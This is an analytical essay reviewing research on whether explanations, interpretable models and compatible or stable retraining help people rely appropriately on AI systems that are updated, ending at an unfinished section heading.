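The best evidence that compatibility helps people is the assembly-line game, in which workers earned more after compatible updates than after incompatible ones. But the researchers wrote Marvin's error boundaries themselves instead of giving workers a model retrained with the dissonance penalty, and the compatible updates made no new errors. Srivastava, Martinez, Yan, Echterhoff and their colleagues measured only how models behave. It is therefore unknown how much users would gain if a developer raised a model's compatibility score from, say, 85% to 95%. To find out, researchers could give experienced users one of two equally accurate updates that differ in compatibility, and compare how often the users follow right and wrong advice.

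The compatibility score doesn't measure how easily users can learn the new errors, so an update with a higher score could leave them worse off. Suppose Marvin used to be right about 80 of every 100 objects, and a worker accepts his advice on those and has the other 20 computed. One update makes him wrong about 15 of the 80, all of them small red circles, and so scores 81%. Another makes him wrong about only 8 and scores 90%, but those 8 are scattered with no pattern that the worker can see.

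With the game's payoffs, a worker who keeps the old habits earns $0.20 per 100 objects after the first update and $1.60 after the second, which has the higher compatibility score. Once the worker has learned to stop trusting Marvin on small red circles, the worker earns $2.60 with the first update but still $1.60 with the second, because its errors follow no rule that could be learned. A developer who chose by compatibility score alone would pick the second update, which is worse for anyone who uses the system long enough to learn its errors.

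## Do explanations and interpretable models help people predict a system?

If explanations do not help people rely appropriately on a system that stays the same, they are unlikely to help when it changes. The claim that they help assumes that explanations make people better at predicting what the model will do, and that better prediction leads to better decisions about when to follow it.

Someone can predict a model's output without knowing whether it is right. Suppose a lender's program rejects every applicant under 25. A loan officer who knows this can predict that it will reject a 22-year-old, but still has to judge whether that applicant would repay the loan.

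### How researchers test prediction

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output for a given input. In a forward simulation test, people see an input and predict the output. In a counterfactual simulation test, they see an input with the model's output and predict the output for an edited version of that input. For example, they might learn that a model classed "slow but touching" as a positive film review, then predict how it will class "slow but competent".

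These tests can easily overstate what people have learned. Some explanations reveal the answer. LIME, for instance, approximates a complex model near one input with a simple weighted sum, and its explanations include a predicted output. People can also score well by working out the correct answer themselves and assuming the model will be right too. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, guarded against both problems by keeping the explained examples separate from the test questions and balancing the questions between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong.

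Their participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The forward test had four stages:

1. Students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
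3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

Besides LIME, the researchers tested three other methods and a composite of all four. Anchor gives a rule under which the model nearly always makes the same prediction. A decision boundary method edits the input step by step until the prediction flips, and a prototype method compares the input with a similar known case. The table shows how many percentage points students gained or lost after seeing the explanations. It groups the same answers by task and then by type of test.

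| | Film reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant: LIME on the income task (*p* = 0.014) and the prototype method on the counterfactual test (*p* = 0.032). Even if no method worked, about one comparison in 20 would be significant by chance. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice, since everyone answered the same questions twice. But the margins of error were around 8 to 13 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect.

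The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's behaviour. These ratings did not predict how much the explanations helped on the counterfactual test. For example, students rated the composite explanations among the best, but these did not clearly help them. A developer who chose an explanation method by asking users which they liked could easily pick one from which they learn little.

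Researchers can test language models' explanations of their own answers in a similar way. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, a 2023 paper by Yanda Chen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues, checked these expectations against the actual answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The explanations often led people to expect answers the models did not give, and the more convincing explanations were no better for predicting answers. Both models are now old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

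### Can people use a model they can see through?

Interpretable models avoid the risk that a separate explanation misdescribes the model, which is one reason the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin prefers them for important decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people use such models better. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

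The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and adds up the results. Each participant saw a version with either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw these amounts, while others saw only the model's predictions. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the two versions gave identical predictions after rounding. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

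In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned their actual prices. For each of 12 more apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were unusual because they had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high.

People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they did not follow it significantly more closely than people with an opaque eight-feature model followed theirs. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than they were. On unusual apartments, people who could see a model's workings were less likely to correct its mistakes than people who could not.

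A second experiment with prices typical of the whole United States gave much the same results. In the third, people estimated each price before and after they saw the model's prediction. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, which is how far people move towards a recommendation:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's prediction − first estimate).

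If someone first estimates an apartment's price at $1 million, sees a model's prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1.1 million, they have moved halfway toward the prediction, so they gave it a weight of 0.5. This weight did not differ meaningfully between the transparent two-feature model and the opaque eight-feature one. However, people with the transparent model corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had looked at the apartment before they looked at the model.

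The fourth experiment tested that explanation. Some participants saw a note pointing out an apartment's unusual combination of features, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the model's workings almost disappeared. The researchers conclude that the extra detail had probably distracted people from the apartment itself. A later, unplanned analysis of the first two experiments supports this. People who saw the workings of the eight-feature model did worst at predicting it, and their own price estimates were the least accurate.

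Transparency therefore helped people predict the model only when there was little information to take in. A warning about the input, not transparency, helped them catch the model's mistakes, and they could have used that warning without knowing anything about how the model worked.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

In 2021 Gagan Bansal, who had led the assembly-line game research, and his colleagues tested whether explanations help people and AI do better together than either does alone. Participants judged beer and book reviews or answered questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

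More elaborate explanations can have the same effect. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 people decide whether loan applicants were creditworthy, both before and after seeing advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group received no explanations. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including the importance of each feature and the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. Three other groups could get the same information through a chat, which was either scripted, scripted with references to the user's own reasons, or run by a language model.

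The last two columns of the table give the ratios that Schemmer and colleagues proposed for measuring appropriate reliance.

| Explanations | Average time | Accuracy | Switched to correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 minutes | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 minutes | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Scripted chat | 52 minutes | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Scripted chat using the user's reasons | 45 minutes | 64% | 52% | 26% |
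| Chat with a language model | 62 minutes | 63% | 48% | 11% |

Every kind of explanation made people significantly worse at resisting wrong advice, and the language model made them worse than the dashboard did. Only the basic scripted chat made people significantly more likely to switch to correct advice. Accuracy did not differ significantly, because the AI was right more often than wrong and the gains roughly offset the losses. Every group would have done better by always accepting the advice. Each person judged only ten applicants, and at most three of those decisions tested whether they could resist wrong advice, but the difference between the groups was large.

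People who used the dashboard or a scripted chat rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did. He et al. suggest that these participants had an illusion of explanatory depth, meaning they thought they understood the AI better than they did. The experiment did not test this directly, but the language model group, which resisted wrong advice least, also did worse than the other explanation groups at identifying which features mattered most to the AI. A questionnaire on predictability could therefore falsely reassure a developer.

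### Should people decide before they see the advice?

Users may accept wrong advice because they never stop to think about it. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways to make people think about advice, in a task about choosing ingredients for healthier meals. They made people wait for the advice, let them choose whether to see it, or had them make their own decision before seeing it. These designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people liked them less.

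Five years later, *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found that having people decide first had the opposite effect. About 300 participants looked at the records of 15 university students and judged who was likely to drop out, helped by an AI that was wrong about four of the students. Some participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, while others had to make their own decision first. Those who decided first accepted wrong predictions significantly more often, whether or not they saw explanations.

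The researchers expected that people who didn't care much about an imaginary task would stick to their first answer. Instead, the time they had spent on the case seemed to make them more open to the AI's view. But in the same group's earlier data, people who had thought longer about their first decision were less likely to change it. Task and setting may matter more than the order of the steps. Neither dropout study gave people feedback after each case on whether they had been right.

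The 2026 experiment also could not show how much explanations can help, because the researchers chose the AI's mistakes at random and then generated explanations to fit its predictions. This left no systematic weakness for the explanations to reveal. If a real model put too much weight on unpaid tuition fees, for example, an explanation that listed this factor might help users spot the mistake.

### When is an explanation worth reading?

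In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they stand to gain. If the advice has a 20% chance of being wrong and accepting a mistake costs 50 cents, a check that always catches mistakes is worth 10 cents on average. Someone who would give up 15 cents to avoid the effort of checking will accept the advice unchecked. An explanation that cuts the effort to the equivalent of 5 cents makes checking worthwhile, but one as hard to follow as the task itself does not.

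In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit from a maze with the help of a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. A larger reward for correct answers also reduced overreliance. Checking whether a highlighted route runs through a wall takes much less effort than finding a route through a hard maze. A list of the factors behind a medical prediction doesn't make the prediction easier to check in this way, because a doctor can agree that every factor matters and still not know whether the prediction is right.

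People also seem to save effort when the advice agrees with them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) used the dropout task with highlighted data, bar charts or written explanations. To test attention, they hid an instruction in one explanation telling people to choose the wrong answer. Among people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. Everyone who was shown the hidden instruction had already given the same answer as the AI, so they had little reason to read on. Across the whole study, people spent about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

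Skipping explanations makes sense while a system's errors stay rare and familiar. If an update then makes the system wrong in new cases, users who do not know about the change have no reason to start reading them.

### Why do the results conflict?

Some of the disagreement between studies arises because checking takes more effort in some than in others. The reader's background also matters. In the 2025 dropout study, people without experience of AI who read written explanations switched to the AI's answer in 77% of cases when it was right and they were wrong. But they also switched in 73% of cases when they were right and it was wrong, so the explanations persuaded them almost regardless of whether the AI was right. Among people with AI experience, the figures were 51% and 37%, so they were better at telling right from wrong advice but rejected more of the good advice. These comparisons were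 exploratory and experience was not randomised, so something else about the experienced people may account for the difference.

Knowing the subject is different from knowing about AI. For example, a doctor may know a great deal about a disease but very little about how a diagnostic program fails. In the 2026 study, people who said they knew more about university life reported more trust in the system, but they did not follow it significantly more or less often.

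Some studies measure how much people say they trust a system, and others measure how often they follow it. Spillner and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of only 0.25 between the two, so differences in reported trust accounted for about 6% of the variance in how often people agreed with the AI. Explanations were associated with higher reported trust among people who had decided first and lower trust among those who had not, but they had no significant effect on overreliance in either group. A researcher who had measured only trust could have concluded that explanations help or harm depending on whether people decide first.

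The same explanation can affect reliance in opposite ways. In a 2026 experiment reported in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people whether used cars were worth more than $15,000. They altered some of the data so that the AI was wrong half the time. Half the participants saw how much each feature contributed to the AI's answer, and they rated the AI somewhat more transparent than the others did.

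People who found the AI more transparent tended to overrely on it more, giving up a correct answer for a wrong one (a total effect of +0.17 in the researchers' statistical model). They also tended to think the AI more competent and to hold it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes went with accepting more wrong advice. These two indirect effects added up to +0.43. With both attitudes held constant, greater perceived transparency went with less overreliance (a direct effect of −0.26).

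Matschak and colleagues measured these attitudes in a questionnaire after the task, so they cannot tell whether the attitudes led people to follow the AI or the other way round. Someone who had followed the AI throughout might later call it competent to justify having done so. The experiment is also weaker evidence against explanations than it appears from the model, because the correlation between seeing explanations and giving up correct answers was only 0.105, too small to distinguish from zero with 200 people.

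### Explanations that change with the user's trust

Since explanations can increase both good and bad reliance, an assistant might do better to offer them only when they are likely to help. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this with members of the public answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, made a final choice and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

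Doctors' trust in the AI was correlated with how they treated its next piece of advice. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then had the assistant give reasons for its answer when the trust rating was 4 or lower. In a separate experiment, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong when the rating was 9 or 10. The table compares the results with those of an assistant that never gave reasons, and shows the range across tasks.

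| Trust | What the assistant added | Main effect | Total inappropriate reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Reasons for its answer | 13–31% less underreliance | 9–38% lower | 10–19% better |
| 9 or 10 | Reasons against its answer | 10–23% less overreliance | 19–36% lower | 8–20% better |

The largest improvements, 38% less inappropriate reliance and 20% better accuracy, come from different experiments. Both cover only problems where the user and the AI initially disagreed and the user's trust was either low or high. The improvement across all disagreements was smaller. "Total inappropriate reliance" is the rate of overreliance plus the rate of underreliance, so it is not the share of decisions that people got wrong.

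The groups may also have differed in ways the comparison does not account for. An explanation can change a user's trust, and therefore which later problems count as low-trust or high-trust. Users who received supporting reasons also had to wait 15 seconds before making their final choice, and the wait alone may have made some of them reconsider. In another experiment, a ten-second pause after the advice, with no explanation, reduced overreliance among people with high trust.

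The timing seems to matter, because assistants that gave reasons every time did not bring similar benefits. Doctors who always saw supporting reasons were less accurate than doctors who saw none. The approach also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1, raising accuracy after an initial disagreement from 58% to 68% on problems where trust was low or high.

However, an interface that changes with the user's trust may be harder to predict. The assistant lists reasons for doubt because the user gave a high trust rating, and the list can appear beside a correct answer as easily as a wrong one. Users will probably take it as a sign that this particular answer is shaky. They could then come to believe a false rule, that the AI is usually right when it offers no doubts. Billings and Woods had a similar worry about adaptive automation in cockpits.

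Srinivasan and Thomason did not measure whether users could predict the assistant. Most of their experiments also could not show whether adaptation makes an error boundary harder to learn, because chance determined whether each of the simulated AI's answers was right, and its confidence was the only clue. Participants supplied the trust ratings themselves, so they could have worked out what triggered the explanations. But most real systems would have to infer trust from behaviour, and the methods the researchers tried were poor at this, so the changes would seem more arbitrary to users. The researchers recommend telling people that the assistant is estimating their trust, which might reduce the problem.

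If an update makes a system worse, an assistant of this kind could help users who still trust the system by giving them reasons for doubt, even if they haven't noticed the change. But it responds to how much people trust the system, not to whether that trust is justified. If the update made the system much better and users came to trust it for good reason, the assistant would start giving them reasons to doubt its own correct answers.

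## Do explanations stay valid when a model is retrained?

An explanation describes the model as it was when the explanation was produced. Retraining can change the reasons behind a prediction even when the prediction stays the same. It can also make an earlier explanation misleading. For example, a loan applicant may take an explanation to mean that certain changes will get them a loan, make those changes, and still be rejected by the retrained model.

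### The same answer for different reasons

Suppose a hospital scores patients on their risk of readmission and flags anyone who reaches 4 points. At first, patients get 2 points if they are over 75, 2 if they have been admitted before and 1 if they have diabetes. After retraining, being over 75 is worth 1 point, an earlier admission is still worth 2 and diabetes is worth 2. A patient over 75 with diabetes but no earlier admission scores 3 under both versions (2 + 1, then 1 + 2), so the hospital does not flag them. But age now counts for less than diabetes instead of more.

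Feature agreement measures this kind of change. Researchers list the *k* features that contributed most to a prediction under each model, count the features that appear on both lists, and divide by *k*. For example, a patient with all three risk factors gets 5 under both versions of the hospital's score. The top two features are age and earlier admission in the old version, and earlier admission and diabetes in the new one. Only earlier admission is on both lists, so with *k* = 2, feature agreement is 0.5. The measure ignores the order of the features, so it would be 1 for the patient with only age and diabetes, even though the two have swapped places.

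Two models can make the same prediction for different reasons. Wang and Yin cite 2019 research in which Vivian Lai and colleagues compared text classifiers and found that two models' most important features were not always more similar when the models gave the same label. Different explanation methods also often give different results for the same model, so a fair comparison of two versions has to use the same method for both.

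### How much do a model's reasons change?

Insurers retrain their pricing models often because contracts are short and the data change quickly. Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, measured changes in models that need no separate explanation method. These models add up a separate effect for each feature and, in some cases, for pairs of features, so anyone can plot each effect and compare it with the previous version.

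For each customer, the researchers square the difference between the old and new value of each effect and add up the squares. They then average these sums over all customers. Squaring keeps opposite changes from cancelling out the way they can in a prediction. In the hospital example, the older patient with diabetes gets 1 point less for age and 1 point more for diabetes, so the sum is 1² + 1² = 2, although the total score has not changed.

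Côté and Côté simulated updates on three public car insurance datasets, each with 100,000 to 184,000 policyholders. The table gives the ranks for one dataset, averaged across models of how often customers claim, how much each claim costs and the total cost. A rank of 1 is best.

| Type of model | How it treats a numerical feature | Stability of effects | Stability of predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
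| Generalised linear model | One straight-line effect | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Generalised additive model | A smooth curve | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Explainable boosting machine | A stepped curve, plus effects for selected pairs | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| XGBoost | Many decision trees, too complex to read | Not measurable | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The more flexible models were generally more accurate, but their predictions changed more after retraining. Much of the change in the curves occurred where there were few data, such as for very old cars. In the explainable boosting machine, most of the pairs that added a lot of instability appeared in only one of the two versions. If a customer's premium depended on such a pair before the update, that reason would be missing from the explanation afterwards. The researchers split the data without using dates, so the instability probably reflects retraining itself more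 than any change in drivers or claims.

### Do people react when the reasons change?

Wang and Yin studied users' reactions in three experiments. In the first, participants judged whether 30 mushrooms were poisonous. They saw five features of each mushroom, such as the texture of its cap, and made their own judgement. They then saw an AI's prediction, with the two features that had contributed most to it, and made a final decision. Nobody told them whether they or the AI had been right.

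The first 15 mushrooms repeated three patterns, so that people could learn how the AI worked. For example, it predicted "poisonous" when the cap was smooth and the gills were close together. The researchers then announced an update and made everyone wait for it. For the other 15 mushrooms, each participant got one of three retrained models. All three gave the same predictions as the old model would have, but their explanations differed from the old ones to varying degrees.

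The other two experiments followed the same procedure with loan applications, a subject on which most people have opinions. In a pilot study, 184 people had judged that the size of the loan and the applicant's income and credit score were relevant to whether the applicant would default. They had judged the applicant's state, the month of the loan and the month in which the applicant first opened a credit account irrelevant. In one experiment, the old model's explanations cited irrelevant features, and the update replaced some or all of those features with relevant ones. In the other, the update did the reverse.

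The table compares people whose explanations changed most with people whose explanations stayed the same. Changes in reported trust are in standard deviations.

| | Mushrooms | Loans, explanations became more sensible | Loans, explanations became less sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid participants | 361 | 394 | 412 |
| Feature agreement with the old model in the three groups | 1.0, 0.6, 0.1 | 1.0, 0.5, 0.07 | 1.0, 0.5, 0.03 |
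| Reported trust, everyone | No reliable difference | +0.27 | −0.20 |
| Reported trust, people who had learned all three patterns | No reliable difference | +0.52 | −0.52 |
| How often people followed the AI | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

The participants who noticed that the explanations had changed were mostly those who had learned the patterns, a group that made up fewer than a third of participants in each experiment. In the last experiment, only this group clearly noticed. The shifts in trust also came mainly from them, and the margins of error for those shifts just included zero when all participants were counted.

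Among people who had learned the patterns, those who saw a bigger change in the explanations tended to think the new model was more accurate. Wang and Yin suggest that people expect a new version to be better, as advertisements usually claim. If so, a change in the explanations could reassure some users when it should make them look more closely.

The new models in this study predicted exactly what the old one would have, so people had no need to react to the changed explanations when deciding whether to follow a model. Those who trusted the model less but followed it as often as before may have been acting sensibly. Their behavior doesn't establish that people ignore changes in explanations. Because the predictions didn't change, the study also cannot show whether changed explanations warn users of new errors. To test that, a researcher would have to change both the predictions and the explanations,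 and see whether users catch more of the new errors when they can see the new explanations.

Wang and Yin's measure of reliance could also have hidden an effect. They counted how often people's final decisions matched the AI's predictions, whether or not the predictions were correct. The AI was right in 12 of the last 15 cases, so someone who rejected only its three wrong predictions and someone who rejected only three correct ones would both have followed it 80% of the time.

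Wang and Yin say they made the changes in the explanations unusually obvious, and they infer that subtler changes in real systems are also unlikely to affect how often people follow a model. This is plausible when only the reasons change. But a lending model that starts to rely on the month of the loan will probably make some odd decisions before long, and a loan officer who saw the new reason and a strange rejection together might well react.

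### When advice to an applicant expires

Counterfactual explanations are especially vulnerable to retraining because people may act on them months later. Suppose a bank tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would approve her loan if she earned £5,000 more. A year later she earns £35,000 and applies again, but the bank has since retrained its model, which now approves people like her only from £36,000, so she is rejected again. Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, call such a case an unfortunate counterfactual event. This can happen even when the advice is realistic, achievable and simple.

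The usual method of producing these explanations makes the problem worse. Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed searching for the altered application *c* that minimises

*L*(*h*(*c*), *y*) + *d*(*x*, *c*).

Here *x* is the original application, *h* is the model and *y* is the outcome the applicant wants. The first term grows as the model's output for *c* gets further from that outcome, and the second is the distance between *c* and the original application. The method therefore searches for the smallest change that gets approval. This tends to put the applicant just past the model's cutoff, so a small shift in the cutoff is enough to make the advice invalid.

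The second rejection may be correct, although Ferrario and Loi describe it as a mistake by the retrained model. If interest rates have risen, £35,000 may now be too little to repay the loan. Even so, the applicant went to the trouble of doing what the bank suggested and was still rejected, so she has reason to trust the bank less.

A bank could prevent these events by never retraining its model, but Ferrario and Loi do not consider that practical. Wachter and colleagues suggested treating the explanation as a promise, so that the bank would approve anyone who met its terms within a set period, even if the model had changed. Ferrario and Loi note that this leaves open how a company would handle hundreds of such promises at once. They propose retraining the model using the explanations the bank has already given. The bank could do this by adding the promised cases to the training data as approvals,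 which would make the model more likely to approve applicants who met the terms. But this would also train the model to treat these applicants as creditworthy before any of them had repaid a loan.

The bank could also give advice with a safety margin. Ferrario and Loi returned to the subject in 2022 with *The robustness of counterfactual explanations over time*, and *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) belongs to the same line of research. If the bank expects retraining to move the income requirement by no more than £2,000, it can tell the applicant to earn £7,000 more. With an income of £37,000, she would have been approved after the requirement changed to £36,000. However, she must earn £2,000 more than the current model requires, and the advice still fails if the requirement rises by more than the bank expected.

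These remedies protect the applicant more than the loan officer who uses the model every day. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) distinguishes between the two. Research on voided counterfactuals mainly concerns guidance for people affected by a decision, while a user needs to know how an update affects their own reliance on the system. An officer who has learned that £35,000 is enough will be wrong after the update, even if the bank keeps its promise to every earlier applicant. Keeping those promises could make the system harder to learn, because the officer would see it approve some people on £35,000 and reject others.

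### Can users see what changed in an interpretable model?

Rudin argued in 2019 for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions, and Hatherley extends that argument to model updates. A post-hoc explanation covers only the current version of a model, so it cannot show users what an update changed. Even if users had kept an explanation from the old version, a difference between the two explanations might not reflect a real change in the model, because both are approximations. With an interpretable model, users can compare the actual rules. Hatherley argues that this could help users adjust to a new version sooner and could eliminate update opacity, in which users cannot say why the same input now gives a different output.

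The hospital's score shows how this would work. A patient with one risk factor or none cannot reach 4 points under either version, which leaves four groups to check:

| Risk factors | Old score | New score | Result of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, earlier admission and diabetes | 5 | 5 | Still flagged |
| Age and earlier admission | 4 | 3 | No longer flagged |
| Earlier admission and diabetes | 3 | 4 | Newly flagged |
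| Age and diabetes | 3 | 3 | Still not flagged |

A nurse can see that an older patient with an earlier admission but no diabetes is no longer flagged because age is now worth one point less. The nurse can also work out, before meeting any of the patients, that the update affects only two groups. Explanations of individual predictions would not reveal these groups unless someone happened to ask about patients in them.

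However, the nurse cannot tell from the points whether the hospital was right to stop flagging those patients. The apartment-price experiments also showed that seeing a model's workings does not necessarily make its mistakes easier to catch. Users of an interpretable model can therefore find out where its outputs have changed much more easily than where its error boundary has moved.

### When an interpretable model is hard to follow

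Three items and a cutoff are about as simple as a model can be. A small decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions, is also easy to read. But Bertsimas, Dunn and Paskov (2022) warn in *Stable Classification* that small changes in the training data can lead to large changes in the model, and that single trees are especially prone to this.

A decision tree usually starts with the question that best separates the cases. If age and earlier admission are almost equally informative, retraining with a few new patients can change which comes first. The later questions may then change too, because each depends on which patients reach it. Yet the old and new trees can still make the same decisions. If a hospital flags only patients who are both older and previously admitted, the order of the two questions does not matter. A doctor who compares the two diagrams could easily think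 that the update changed far more than it did.

Another problem is that a large decision tree can itself become opaque, as Hatherley acknowledges. Three yes-or-no items produce eight kinds of patient, but 20 produce more than a million, too many for anyone to check in a table.

The insurance models are readable only in a limited sense. Côté and Côté require that people can see exactly what each feature or pair of features contributes, and they exclude combinations of three or more because these are hard to plot. They don't require that a person can work out a prediction by hand, which strict simulatability would require. With 11 features, such a model could include 11 separate effects and up to 55 pairs. An underwriter could see that the curve for vehicle age had changed and still have little idea which customers would pay more.

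People also disagree about how much accuracy interpretable models give up. The ethicist Alex John London argues that preferring them could lead to worse outcomes, while Rudin says they often perform as well as black boxes. The insurance results partly support both. On average, the explainable boosting machine ranked level with XGBoost in accuracy, so a readable model did not have to be less accurate. But the generalised linear model, whose straight lines are the easiest to follow, ranked last on the same data. On another of the three datasets, the linear model was about as good as XGBoost at predicting how often customers would claim. Most of these results are ranks, which do not show how large the differences were.

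Hatherley adds that a slightly less accurate model might still lead to better decisions if its users adapted to updates faster, though he treats this as an empirical question. Researchers could test it by giving experienced users either a readable model or a more accurate opaque one, updating both models, and comparing the two groups' decisions over the following weeks.

### Keeping successive models similar

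If users find it hard to follow a large change, a developer can try to make it smaller. One method, which Côté and Côté call sequential modelling, starts the new model from the old one's predictions and trains it only to correct them. For the explainable boosting machine, this roughly halved the instability of the effects in eight of nine tests. It also reduced how much predictions changed between versions by 30% to 88%, both for that model and for XGBoost. Accuracy usually fell by less than 1%.

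The researchers also tried keeping the old model's training settings instead of choosing new ones. This made the explainable boosting machine more stable in most tests, again with little loss of accuracy. Both strategies might reduce accuracy more after a real change in the market, when some of what the old model learned is out of date.

*Stable Update of Regression Trees* (2024) describes a method that controls how much a single regression tree can change when it is updated. The strength of this control varies between data points, depending on how uncertain the model is about each one.

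Bertsimas, Digalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Machine Learning Model Retraining via Slowly Varying Sequences*, offer a more general method. It works for several types of model, including regressions, trees and neural networks, and lets the developer decide how much accuracy to give up for stability:

1. Divide the data by date into successive batches, each of which includes all the earlier data.
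2. Train a set of candidate models on each batch.
3. Discard any candidate whose error is more than a chosen percentage, *α*, above the lowest error for its batch.
4. From those that remain, choose one model per batch so that the total distance between neighbouring models is as small as possible.
5. Deploy the last model in the sequence.

Step 4 minimises *d*(*f*₁, *f*₂) + *d*(*f*₂, *f*₃) + … + *d*(*f*ᴮ⁻¹, *f*ᴮ), where *f*₁, *f*₂, …, *f*ᴮ are the chosen models and *d* is the distance between two of them. This is equivalent to finding the shortest route through a network, which a computer can do quickly.

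Suppose the hospital uses this method with *α* set at 2% and measures distance by adding up the changes in points. On the older data, the score with 2, 2 and 1 points has an error rate of 10.0%, and no other candidate is within the limit. On the newer data, the score with 1, 2 and 2 points has the lowest error rate, at 9.8%, while the original score has 9.9%. Ordinary retraining would switch to the new points to avoid one error per 1,000 patients. This method allows error rates up to 9.8% × 1.02, or just under 10.0%, so the original score still qualifies. The method keeps it because its distance is 0, compared with 2 for the new score, and the staff have nothing to relearn.

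Bertsimas and colleagues tested the method on tasks in healthcare, vision and language, and a large US hospital used it in its system for predicting deaths. On average, giving up 2% of predictive power made the models 30% more stable. In a test with artificial data and linear regression, stability improved by only 2% to 12%, even with *α* as high as 30%. These figures measure the distance between models, so they do not show whether doctors found the updates easier to follow.

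When new data arrive, the method builds a whole new sequence of models and deploys the last one, rather than picking the candidate closest to the version in use. The researchers prefer this because it should keep changes small over many updates. But users never see the earlier models in the sequence. They compare the new model with the one they know, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that the two will be close.

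The choice of distance also matters. Suppose the hospital lowers the points for age from 2 to 1 and changes nothing else, a distance of only 1. Older patients with an earlier admission and no diabetes then lose their flag, and if they made up 60% of flagged patients, most of the flags disappear. If the hospital instead doubles all the points and the cutoff, the points change by 5 in total but every patient gets the same result. Bertsimas and colleagues also let developers measure distance by comparing predictions, which would avoid this problem, but a model chosen that way could still give the same predictions for different reasons.

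## Which changes should users be told about?

Each update will change some outputs, even if the developer keeps successive models similar, so the developer has to decide which changes users need to know about. This decision is harder under update opacity. On Hatherley's strict definition, an update is opaque when even experts who inspect the model cannot say why, in general, it now gives a different output for the same input.

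### How update opacity differs from other kinds of opacity

Suppose a program diagnoses pneumonia from a patient's test results in May and, after an update, diagnoses bronchitis from identical results in June. Training opacity means nobody can say how the records the program learned from produced its internal settings. Inference opacity means nobody can say why the June version diagnoses bronchitis from these results, typically because it has millions of settings, too many for anyone to keep in mind. Hatherley takes both terms from the philosopher Anders Søgaard. Update opacity concerns the change from the May version to the June version, so it mostly affects doctors who remember what the program used to do, rather than those who started in June.

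An experienced doctor who disagrees with a program already has to decide how far to change her mind. After an update, she may also have to decide whether to believe the old version or the new one. Hatherley expects some users to give in to the new version because they are mentally exhausted or assume the latest version must be better. He also expects users to take longer to relearn when they cannot see what changed in the model's reasoning. Both predictions are plausible, but he does not test them.

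In their 2026 paper, Ferrario and Hatherley ask less of the user. A doctor can "say why" an output changed if she understands enough to identify the change, communicate it and act on it, even if she can't explain how the model works. They also include changes outside the model, such as a new threshold or a redesigned screen, if these affect its outputs or how users should interpret them. A doctor may lack the understanding she needs because the developer didn't record what changed, or recorded it in a technical file that she has no time to open or finds too technical to use.

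This looser standard is better for keeping reliance appropriate. A doctor who knows that a program now misses more fractures in children can check those X-rays herself, even if no one can explain the change.

### What explanations, model cards and tests leave out

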